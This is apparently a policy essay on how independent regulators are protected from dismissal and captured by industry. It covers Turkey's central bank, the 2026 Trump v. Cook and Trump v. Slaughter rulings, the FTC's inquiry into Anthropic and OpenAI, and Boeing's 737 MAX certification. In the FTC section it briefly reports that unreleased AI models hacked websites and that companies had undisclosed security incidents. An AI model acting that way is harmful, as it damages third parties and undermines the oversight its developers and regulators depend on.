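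Erdoğan holds the unusual view that high interest rates cause inflation. In July 2019 he dismissed the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, who had kept the main rate at 24%, and said afterwards that Çetinkaya had not followed instructions to cut it. Çetinkaya's successor, Murat Uysal, cut rates sharply, the lira fell, and Erdoğan dismissed him in November 2020. The next governor, Naci Ağbal, raised the rate from 10.25% to 19% in about four months. Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after the last increase, and the lira fell by as much as about 15% when markets reopened.

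Şahap Kavcıoğlu, who had criticized high interest rates in a newspaper column, replaced Ağbal. He began cutting rates that September even though inflation was close to 20%. By October 2022, official annual inflation had reached 85.5%. Most of this came from Turkey's own policies, since inflation in the euro area, where energy prices were also rising, peaked that same month at 10.6%. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed new officials and let them raise the interest rate from 8.5% to 50% in less than a year.

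Turkey changed its central bank governor five times between July 2019 and February 2024, and three of those changes were dismissals. The damage was unusually visible because currency traders reacted within hours, but this did not stop Erdoğan from dismissing governors. He changed course only after several years, when the damage had become very large.

### The Federal Reserve and Lisa Cook

The US Federal Reserve has seven governors, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. Their 14-year terms are staggered, with one ending every two years, so a president can normally fill only two seats in four years. The governors set interest rates with five of the 12 presidents of the regional Reserve Banks, which belong to private commercial banks. The governors must approve the appointment of the regional presidents, so a US president who controlled four seats on the board could eventually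 influence the regional presidents' votes too.

Staggered terms protect the Fed less well when governors leave early, as most do. In August 2025, Adriana Kugler stepped down about five months before her term ended. Fortune (2025) reported that President Donald Trump, who had said he would appoint only Fed officials who supported lower borrowing costs, named his adviser Stephen Miran to replace her. Two other governors were already Trump's appointees, so one more vacancy would let him choose a fourth governor. The Fed funds itself, so he could not use its budget to pressure the remaining governors, and dismissal was the most direct method left.

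On August 20, the head of the federal housing agency, William Pulte, published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor appointed by Joe Biden, of mortgage fraud. Less than 30 minutes later, Trump wrote on social media that she must resign, and five days after that he dismissed her for cause by letter. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), no president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook's term runs until 2038, so a successor could have stayed on the board long after Trump left office.

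Pulte alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, Cook described homes in both Ann Arbor and Atlanta as her primary residence, which can get a borrower a cheaper loan. Cook denies fraud. Her lawyer says she mostly lived in Ann Arbor and that the Atlanta entry was an "isolated notation" (Tucker and Wiseman, 2026, *Trump tries again to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook*). An earlier application to the same lender listed the Atlanta apartment as a vacation home. Cook says the accusation is a pretext and that Trump wants to remove her because she would not give in to pressure over interest rates.

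She sued, and a district judge ordered that she stay in office while the case continued. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. On June 29, 2026, the Court refused by five votes to four.

### What *Trump v. Cook* settled

The Federal Reserve Act lets the president remove a governor "for cause" but does not define the term. The government argued that the president alone decides what counts as cause and that courts cannot review the decision. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, rejected this argument, holding that only the president can decide to remove a governor but that courts can decide whether the reason meets the legal standard. He reasoned that without such review, for-cause protection would be little more than employment at will. Kövesi had lost her post in Romania under this kind of unreviewable standard.

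The two sides also disagreed about how serious a cause must be. The government would have allowed any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, short of a disagreement over policy. Cook proposed a short list of reasons found in other statutes, such as neglect of duty and malfeasance, which would have excluded private conduct before she took office. The majority thought the first definition too lenient and the second too strict. It called for "a substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. The main question is whether the reason shows that the governor is unfit for the job or the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement.

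Roberts explained why a low bar for removal would affect even governors who are never dismissed. If any past mistake could justify removal, governors would think about that when deciding how to vote, so a president could change the Fed's decisions without firing many people.

The majority found that Trump had not followed the required procedure, so it did not need to decide whether his reason was good enough. Under a rule the Court stated in 1901 and 1903, an official with a fixed term and for-cause protection must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer before being removed. Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. A social media post demanding her resignation did not meet this standard. The hearing can take place entirely in writing, and the president does not have to meet the governor or hold anything like a trial.

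The remedy may be the most valuable part of the ruling for an official under attack. The government argued that a wrongly dismissed governor should have to leave at once and perhaps collect back pay later. The Court held that judges can keep a governor in office during the lawsuit if she is likely to win and meets the other usual conditions for a temporary order. Without that power, a US president could exploit the kind of delay that made Kövesi's victory come too late to restore her to office. Cook has kept her vote for more than 15 months since Trump tried to fire her.

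The majority also declared the Fed's protection constitutional, although the government had not challenged it. Roberts distinguished the Fed from the commission whose heads lost their protection the same day in *Trump v. Slaughter* by pointing to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept largely free of presidential control. The president appointed and could remove only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors, and private shareholders chose the rest. The Second Bank was therefore more insulated than the Fed is, but its charter was limited to 20 years, and in 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to extend it. The Fed's charter originally had the same limit, which Congress removed in 1927.

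Four justices dissented, for different reasons. Clarence Thomas thought that any cause would satisfy the "cause" requirement, and that the alleged fraud was enough. He also objected that the early banks, unlike the Fed, had not regulated anyone. Samuel Alito and Amy Coney Barrett criticized the majority for settling large questions at a preliminary stage, and Barrett saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Outside the Court, The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service* (2026) argues that both rulings rely on historical inaccuracies. If so, the Fed's exemption is less secure than the majority's confident language suggests, since a later Court could drop the comparison with the early banks and apply *Slaughter* to the Fed.

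The ruling left Cook's future open. The Court did not decide whether she had done anything wrong, or whether the alleged misstatements would be serious enough to justify removing her if she had. It also did not fully define cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that Congress could settle some of this by listing the permitted causes or specifying how a hearing must work. Congress could also abolish the protection.

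### The second attempt to remove Cook

In a footnote, Roberts wrote that nothing in the district judge's order stopped the president "from trying again". On the day of the ruling, Trump promised to act immediately, according to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception*. On August 5, a White House aide, Dan Scavino, wrote to Cook that Trump was considering removing her, and gave her 21 days to respond. The letter largely repeated the old allegations but added that even if her conduct was not a crime, it appeared to show "gross negligence" in financial matters, as NPR's *Trump renews push to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook* reported. Gross negligence is easier to prove than fraud, and alleging it lets the White House argue that a private mortgage bears on the competence a governor needs.

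In October Trump set up a committee to investigate Cook and called a White House hearing for early November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). The White House calls it a "committee of inquiry", a phrase Roberts had used in his opinion for a panel that President William Howard Taft convened before dismissing two customs officials. The new committee's members are Trump's chief economic adviser, the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, whom Trump appointed, and his choice for labor secretary. The three will recommend whether there is cause to dismiss Cook.

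The White House later moved the hearing to December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). In mid-November Cook's lawyer said she would not take part, calling the committee a façade for a decision Trump had already made. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that officials have threatened to go ahead without her and to hold her absence against her.

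Cook's refusal is risky. The Supreme Court promised her only a chance to respond, not a neutral panel, and a judge might conclude that she had that chance and turned it down. But a hearing before three people who owe their positions to the president is unlikely to change the result. If Trump dismisses her again, the courts will have to decide whether a disputed entry on a mortgage form from before she took office meets the "substantial threshold". A ruling for Trump on these facts would greatly weaken other governors' protection, because a determined investigator could find a similar mistake in many people's financial records.

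### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

The argument for binding a government applies to AI in one respect. A government may sincerely promise to halt any dangerous AI system, then hesitate when the system belongs to a company that employs thousands of voters and has just invested billions. If companies expect this, they have less reason to be careful. Giving the decision to an official who cares more about safety than the government does would make the threat more believable. Rogoff's qualification also applies, since an official who cared only about safety would block useful systems over trivial risks.

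Central banks, however, have a target that anyone can check. Many aim for about 2% inflation, and statisticians publish the actual figure every month. If a bank misses its target for years, legislators have grounds to demand an explanation even though they cannot give it orders. AI safety has no comparable measure. If no disaster happens, the regulator may have done excellent work, the danger may have been small, or the country may have been lucky. The public would therefore have little evidence for judging an AI regulator's work, which makes it harder to justify giving the regulator 14 years in office and a budget that no legislature approves.

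Central banks and AI regulators also make different kinds of decisions. When a central bank raises interest rates, it does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, and the cost falls on millions of borrowers who rarely organize or sue. An AI regulator would have to decide that a particular company had broken a rule, prove it, and impose a fine or halt a product. The company would have a right to defend itself and a strong incentive to do so. The Fed's supervision of individual banks is a closer parallel than its control of interest rates, but the Fed's protection from the White House does little to stop its examiners from being lenient towards banks.

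Posen's argument is especially discouraging for AI. Central banks have a rich, well-organized constituency in finance that wants low inflation, and investors can punish a government within hours for attacking the bank, as they did in Turkey. An AI regulator would face the imbalance Stigler described, because the best-organized interest is the industry it may have to punish. Insurers, or businesses that depend on reliable AI, might come to defend a strict regulator, but neither has as much influence over governments as bond investors do.

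US law is a further obstacle to giving an AI regulator the Fed's protection. The Supreme Court protected the Fed because of its history and its control of money, and no eighteenth-century institution resembles an AI regulator. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the boundaries of the exceptions to *Slaughter* remain unclear, so some new body might still qualify. Congress probably could not avoid the problem by giving the job to the Fed, because Roberts wrote in another footnote that the ruling did not suggest Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy. The Fed's funding would also be hard to copy. The Fed earns interest on securities it buys with money it creates, while an AI regulator would need money from taxpayers or from the companies it oversees.

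## The 2026 Supreme Court ruling on firing US regulators

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces competition and consumer-protection law. On the same day, the Court protected the Federal Reserve's governors in *Trump v. Cook*. The *Slaughter* ruling probably applies to most of the dozens of other US regulators with a design similar to the FTC's. It also takes away the main protection that some lawmakers had wanted to give an AI regulator.

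### The commission model

Congress first used the design in 1887 for a railway regulator, then in 1914 for the FTC. The president appoints the FTC's five commissioners, with the Senate's consent, to staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. The president also chooses the chair from among them. The statute let the president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

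Presidents always had considerable influence under these rules. With five seats and seven-year terms, about three terms expire every four years. The old chair also customarily resigns when the White House changes hands, so a new president could usually build a majority early. But he could not punish his own appointees for a vote he disliked, or remove the other party's commissioners, who saw the same files and could dissent in public.

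The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). William Humphrey was a conservative Republican commissioner who had called the FTC "an instrument of oppression". President Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to his New Deal and fired him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

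Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had ruled that presidents may dismiss executive officials freely, so it had to explain why the FTC was different. It decided that commissioners exercised no executive power. Their work was "quasi-legislative" when they filled in the details of a law and "quasi-judicial" when they decided cases.

Humphrey is an awkward example for supporters of independent regulation because, as Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts in his *Slaughter* concurrence, he had close connections with lumber interests that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. A rule that allows removal only for cause protects a commissioner who favors an industry just as much as one who stands up to it.

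### How Slaughter lost her job

Trump first nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, in 2018, to a seat that the party limit kept from Republicans. The Senate confirmed her for another term in 2024. In January 2025 Trump made Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, the chair. The previous chair resigned, which left two members from each party. In March Trump fired both Democrats without accusing them of anything. He wrote that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

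Slaughter sued and won in the district court. An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, because the Supreme Court had already decided the same question about the same agency in *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court suspended it anyway, so Slaughter stayed out of office while the justices considered the case. Lisa Cook, by contrast, kept her seat at the Fed. By the time the justices ruled against Slaughter, six to three, the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans. The Congressional Research Service counts dozens of dismissals since January 2025 from commissions with similar protection, and lawsuits by members of at least eight agencies.

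### The majority's argument

Chief Justice John Roberts starts from the clause of the Constitution that gives "the executive Power" to a single president. One person cannot enforce every federal law, so the president needs subordinates. They use his power, and voters hold him responsible for how they use it. Roberts concludes that the president must be able to dismiss them at will, because otherwise he would answer for people he cannot control. Much of the opinion is historical and relies above all on a 1789 debate in which the First Congress, while creating the first departments, treated removal as a power the president already had.

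The Supreme Court applied this to the FTC in only a few pages. The agency writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, where it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in September 2025. Roberts considers all of this executive power. The Court overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Roberts also doubts that protected commissions were ever free of politics. In his view, an agency shielded from the president often just becomes more obedient to Congress. He quotes a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, that makes the same point. He also objects that if Congress could impose any reasonable limit on removal, as Slaughter argues, it could put the Environmental Protection Agency, or most of the Justice Department, beyond the president's control.

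### Sotomayor's dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replies that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. She adds that English monarchs could not dismiss all of their officials at will. Congress had been creating protected commissions for nearly 140 years, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted this.

Sotomayor also makes a practical argument, that the commissions' other safeguards depend on for-cause removal. Limits on party membership and seven-year terms mean little if the president can fire commissioners at any time, including everyone from the other party. The commissions were meant to prevent presidents from using regulators to punish enemies or reward friends. Sotomayor accepts that accountability to the president matters, but thinks stability and impartiality do too, and she would let Congress and the president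 decide how to balance them. Presidents had considerable influence even under the old rules, because they chose the chair, shaped the budget and could dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job.

The majority's accountability argument works best for large, visible policies. Few people choose a president because of how the FTC treated one company, and a president in his second term cannot run again. Roberts recognized in *Cook* that easy removal would influence even Fed governors who were never dismissed. FTC commissioners have the same reason to worry about their jobs, though Roberts would presumably answer that they are supposed to respond to the president.

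Gorsuch agrees with the majority but is uneasy about the result. Congress gave commissions broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps only because it thought presidents would not control them, but one person, the president, now does. He writes that a company that has fallen out with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency and then face a hostile rule or a prosecution from another. Congress would also struggle to take these powers back, because it would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

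Gorsuch's preferred remedy is for courts to restrict what agencies can do without clear instructions from Congress. That would limit a president's ability to bully AI companies, but would also make it harder for regulators to extend old statutes to new dangers.

### What the Court left open

The majority declined to define executive power. It left open whether the ruling applies to judges on specialized tribunals such as the Tax Court, or to bodies that only help Congress with its own work. It also did not directly address inferior officers, which leaves it uncertain whether a new independent counsel law would stand. Clarence Thomas did not join the passage reserving these questions, so only five justices supported it.

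Sotomayor asks what will happen to ordinary civil servants and to agencies that mostly decide cases but have some other functions. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. Gorsuch notes that, even without such a ruling, the administration has been moving tens of thousands of posts into a category with weaker job protection. Job protection for staff matters for AI oversight because employees test the models and read companies' documents. Indonesia's anti-corruption commission lost many of its investigators when their employment status changed, while its commissioners remained protected.

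### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

The FTC has since opened an inquiry into two of the leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it an early example of a regulator with strong powers and leaders who lack job security. The inquiry began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. At the time, the public was learning of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed, as Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*.

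On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, on the day the company was pitching its planned stock market listing (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The FTC has no AI-specific statute, so it is relying on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, which can include misleading customers about a product's safety.

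So the threat of dismissal has not made the FTC timid. The Amazon judgment also came after Trump had fired the two Democrats. But in the AI inquiry, at least, the agency has acted in line with the White House, which wanted to look firm after unreleased models hacked websites. Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which has ordered AI companies to report such incidents immediately.

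A senior FTC official told the *New York Post* that the inquiry should not get in the way of American dominance in AI, and that the agency was not asking the companies to stop or change anything, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (杨, *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度，官员称不会妨碍AI主导地位*). The official also described the agency's aims in partisan terms, which is odd because Congress designed the FTC for members of both parties. Democrats wanted to destroy the technology, the official said, and neither the chairman nor the president was interested in that.

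None of this proves that the White House directs the inquiry, and Ferguson may well share Trump's views. A harder test would be a serious violation by a company that the president wanted to protect, because Ferguson could lose his job for pursuing it. In *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm Gibson Dunn expects more White House influence over the FTC's consumer-protection priorities and sharper policy swings between presidents. An AI company's chance of being sanctioned may come to depend on its relations with the current administration as well as on its conduct.

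### Could Congress still create an AI commission?

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that an "independent oversight body" license advanced AI. Industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress that year. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) argues that the ruling prevents such an agency from being independent. Congress could still create one with several members, long terms and a limit on each party's seats. But licensing private companies is almost certainly executive power, so the president could dismiss the members at will.

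The Congressional Research Service suggests some partial substitutes. Congress could require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes at least one member from outside the president's party. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four votes to act and no party can hold more than three seats. If the president fires the two members from outside his party, the remaining three cannot act without a fourth vote.

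Whether this helps depends on what happens when the commission deadlocks. If companies can sell a model until the commission stops them, a supermajority rule makes it easier for the president to protect a favored company, because he only has to keep the commission short of votes. If companies need a licence first, the same rule prevents the president's three allies from approving a dangerous model on their own. He would also need the Senate to confirm a compliant nominee from outside his party. But he could block every new model in the country by leaving seats empty, and companies could legitimately complain about that.

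### The routes that remain

Federal judges have life tenure, so Congress could give the courts a larger role. It could require a judge's approval before the government halts a model, which would protect companies from arbitrary orders. But courts cannot start cases. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that suing to enforce federal law on the public's behalf is an executive job, and private plaintiffs generally need an injury of their own. A president who wants to protect a company can therefore tell his officials not to sue, and private plaintiffs may have to wait until the harm has happened.

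A specialized AI tribunal modelled on the Tax Court might attract judges with more technical knowledge. But the Supreme Court left open whether Congress can protect such judges from removal. Its decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) gives defendants a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, and companies would probably demand the same right in comparable AI cases.

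Congress could instead use its own official. The Comptroller General, who runs GAO, serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him or her. *Slaughter* permits bodies like this, since Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its functions. But *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) limits the powers Congress can give such an official. In that case, the Court struck down the Comptroller General's power to determine spending cuts the president had to carry out. Congress can remove the Comptroller General, and it may not keep that power over someone who executes the law.

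A congressional AI inspector would therefore resemble an inspector general with more job security. It could test models and publish its findings, but officials whom the president can fire would decide whether to act on them. Publishing could still be useful, because a problem is more embarrassing to ignore once the public knows about it.

The president has less power over state officials. *Slaughter* concerns the federal presidency and does not let the president fire anyone who works for a state. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of its chatbot's users. A group of state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, the day the FTC sent out its demands, for allegedly misleading users about safety. States can act even when the federal government does not want to. But Congress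 can override state laws, and the Constitution limits a state's powers over companies based elsewhere. State officials also have to worry about politicians and employers in their own state.

Private bodies are the remaining option. The government could license independent verification organizations to assess AI systems, and the president would have no direct power to fire their staff. But courts limit how much government power a private body can hold. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let a private company help calculate the charges for a telecoms subsidy because a federal agency kept the final say. The rules on removal can also apply to a body that Congress calls private. In 2010, the Court treated the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as part of the government, although Congress had labelled it a private corporation, and struck down its members' double layer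 of protection from removal.

The safest legal design therefore puts the private body under a federal agency whose head the president can dismiss. The agency might withdraw a critical evaluator's licence or refuse to use its findings. According to the Wallstreetcn report, the FTC is already investigating METR, a Berkeley organization that evaluates AI models. There may be good reasons for the investigation, but it shows that the government can act against evaluators outside it.

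### Should an elected president control AI regulation?

Wilf-Townsend thinks private bodies are worth trying despite these limits, largely because of how the executive branch treated Anthropic in 2026. After the company refused certain contract terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign entities. A court blocked the designation. In June, three days after Anthropic launched two new models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it to suspend foreigners' access to them. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone for a time, and said the order did not detail the security concern. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the government had reasons to worry about cyberattacks, but objects that it acted without published standards and apparently singled out one company.

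He proposes a modest buffer. The government would review private auditors' licences or contracts only occasionally and would have to follow a formal process to end them, so it could not dismiss an auditor at short notice. Routine tests by outside experts would also give the public results to compare with the government's claims. He does not want full independence, because he thinks the public should have some control over such an important industry.

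Supporters of presidential control make a stronger claim. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, writes for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a group that litigates against government overreach. She objects that protected commissioners could make policy, prosecute people and judge disputes with "no meaningful check on their power". This is an overstatement, because courts reviewed commissions' decisions and Congress controlled their budgets. But the objection has some force for AI, where a decision to halt a major model could affect national security and millions of users. In a democracy, voters should probably have some way to replace whoever decides how much risk is acceptable.

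In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman tries to satisfy both sides by separating measurement from decisions. He runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification. In his plan, competing private testers would measure what models can do and report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department. Elected or accountable officials would then decide how to respond. Since the testers would issue no orders, he thinks they would not be exercising government power.

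The plan's main weakness is that the head of the testing body answers to the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire at will. One reader replied to Freedman that the Commerce Department had just pulled two models over a single reported flaw, and asked what would make an administration respect a measurement it disliked. Publishing the results directly and letting Congress and the states act on them would help, and Freedman proposes a version of both.

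His division between facts and political choices also leaves out the decision that most needs protection, which is whether a particular company, perhaps a donor or a critic, has exceeded the acceptable level of risk. Elected officials have a good claim to set that level for every company, but a much weaker claim to judge individual cases. A protected federal commission could have judged those cases under rules set by politicians. After *Slaughter*, Congress can give them to officials the president can fire, or try to move more of them to the courts.

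## The regulators of Boeing and of US savings banks

Rules that protect a regulator from the president do little to protect it from the companies it oversees. Critics often cite two US regulators as examples of capture. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised several of the mortgage lenders that collapsed in 2008.

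A disaster does not prove capture, because an honest regulator can be understaffed or wrong. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warn that people often allege capture on thin evidence. Under a stricter test that Carpenter proposes in the same book, anyone who alleges capture should say what policy would have served the public, show that the regulator moved away from it towards the industry's wishes, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the move.

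### How Boeing's employees came to certify its aircraft

The FAA is part of the Transportation Department. The president appoints its administrator, with the Senate's consent, for a five-year term. Congress sets its budget, and most of the money comes from taxes on air travel, so the agency does not depend on fees from Boeing. It can fine a manufacturer, refuse to certify an aircraft or ground a whole fleet.

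Federal law also lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, which it has done for more than 50 years. Other countries' aviation authorities do the same, because a manufacturer's engineers know a new aircraft better than officials can. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the arrangement changed. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, many of them company employees, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a program that let experienced manufacturers choose and manage these people. About 1,500 Boeing employees came to act on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid and supervised them. Company managers screened their questions to the FAA, which saved the agency time but made it harder for a worried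 engineer to reach an official.

Delegating routine work was supposed to free the FAA's own staff to examine new and risky features. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certifying the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 tasks. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers.

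One of the new features was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the airflow. In both crashes, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover. An international panel that reviewed the certification found that the FAA had at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing.

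In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Several of Boeing's delegated employees knew about this test, but none told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

FAA offices also failed to share information with each other. In 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more authority over the aircraft. Staff in the FAA office that took part in test flights knew about the redesign but did not tell other offices. The FAA's Boeing office and the group that set pilot training learned of it only after the first crash. By then the training group had let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

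Boeing surveyed its delegated employees in November 2016. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about what would happen if they reported it.

### Did Boeing capture the FAA?

The House staff blamed "regulatory capture" for the FAA's weak oversight. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a narrower conclusion in 2021. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the process did not ensure enough independence for the Boeing employees to whom the FAA had delegated certification work.

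Much of the MCAS failure looks more like ignorance than capture. Officials who had never heard of the simulator test could not have ignored it to please Boeing. The stronger evidence of capture comes from cases in which the FAA's specialists understood a risk and their managers sided with the company.

For example, fragments from an engine that breaks apart can cut the cables that control the 737 MAX's rudder, though the cables played no part in either crash. At least six FAA specialists refused to accept Boeing's case that the design met the safety rule, and a review panel agreed with them. FAA managers approved the design anyway, against the advice of at least 18 of the agency's own staff. Managers are entitled to overrule engineers, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that these managers never gave a persuasive answer to the objections.

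A similar dispute arose over Boeing's earlier 787. A former FAA engineer testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the aircraft's lithium batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's delegated staff, who decided against it. After two battery incidents involving fire and smoke in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel container.

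These cases meet most of Carpenter's test. The FAA's own experts had set out a safer policy, and their managers chose the one Boeing preferred. There is less evidence of what Boeing did to persuade those managers. A survey of the FAA's safety staff in late 2019 and early 2020 offers some, because 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. But only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and they replied after two crashes had damaged the agency's reputation. Most respondents (71%) thought their immediate manager supported safety, so the problem may have been concentrated among senior officials.

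Congress had also encouraged delegation. A law signed in October 2018, weeks before the first crash, required the FAA, with some exceptions, to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a manufacturer's approved manual, according to amendment notes reproduced by the trade law website CustomsMobile. The law came too late to affect the certification of the 737 MAX, but it suggests that some of the pressure on the FAA to trust manufacturers came through elected politicians, as Stigler's theory would predict.

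To avoid these mistakes, the FAA needed more engineers, better information from Boeing, and a way for its specialists to challenge their managers. Giving the administrator a longer term or protection from dismissal would probably not have prevented them, since a confirmed administrator with a five-year term led the agency for most of the certification.

### Penalties and the 2020 reforms

In 2015, before the crashes, the FAA settled 13 enforcement matters with Boeing, including falsified records at subcontractors and tools left inside aircraft. Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it did not improve. It had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the period of the violations, so the payment was unlikely to change its behavior much.

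After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the fleet on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and others had already acted. A grounding order costs a manufacturer far more than a fine of a few million dollars, so officials may hesitate to issue one.

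Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* in December 2020. The act removed the FAA's duty to "delegate fully," limited delegation, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. The FAA now directly approves the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf, and must appoint safety advisors to communicate with them, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*.

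The law also protects those employees from their own bosses. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020) prohibits supervisors at makers of large aircraft from interfering with the employees' certification work, and supervisors who do so risk a civil penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains that interference includes putting undue pressure on the employees and assigning them unrelated work.

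Boeing still employs and pays these people, so the ban depends on someone reporting violations. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for a group of safety violations. In one of them, an employee pressed a colleague with delegated authority to sign off on a 737 MAX that the colleague believed did not meet the standards. The case shows that such pressure continued after 2020, and that the FAA could now find out about it and treat it as an offence. In the month it proposed the fine, the FAA also began letting Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft again, work it had taken away from the company in 2019.

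### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Savings banks, also called thrifts, take deposits and lend mostly to home buyers. Hundreds of them failed in the 1980s, so in 1989 Congress abolished their regulator and created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) inside the Treasury Department. The president appointed its director, with the Senate's consent, for a five-year term. The OTS could fine a thrift, remove its executives, order it to stop a practice, or close it.

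Thrifts funded the OTS through compulsory fees that rose with their size. But US lenders could choose among several kinds of banking licence, each with its own regulator, and a thrift that switched to another regulator's licence stopped paying the OTS. The OTS therefore depended on keeping the lenders it supervised.

Countrywide, then the largest US mortgage lender, used this freedom in 2007. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, had supervised its bank, and the Federal Reserve had supervised the parent company. Countrywide turned the bank into a thrift, and in March the OTS took over supervision of both companies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis, later quoted an internal Countrywide paper that described the OTS as less intrusive than the Fed.

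Within months of switching to the OTS, Countrywide was in serious trouble, and in January 2008 it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. It had made many of its bad loans before the switch, so the OTS is unlikely to have caused its collapse. The episode is better evidence that lenders could choose their regulator, which gave regulators a reason to advertise lenient supervision.

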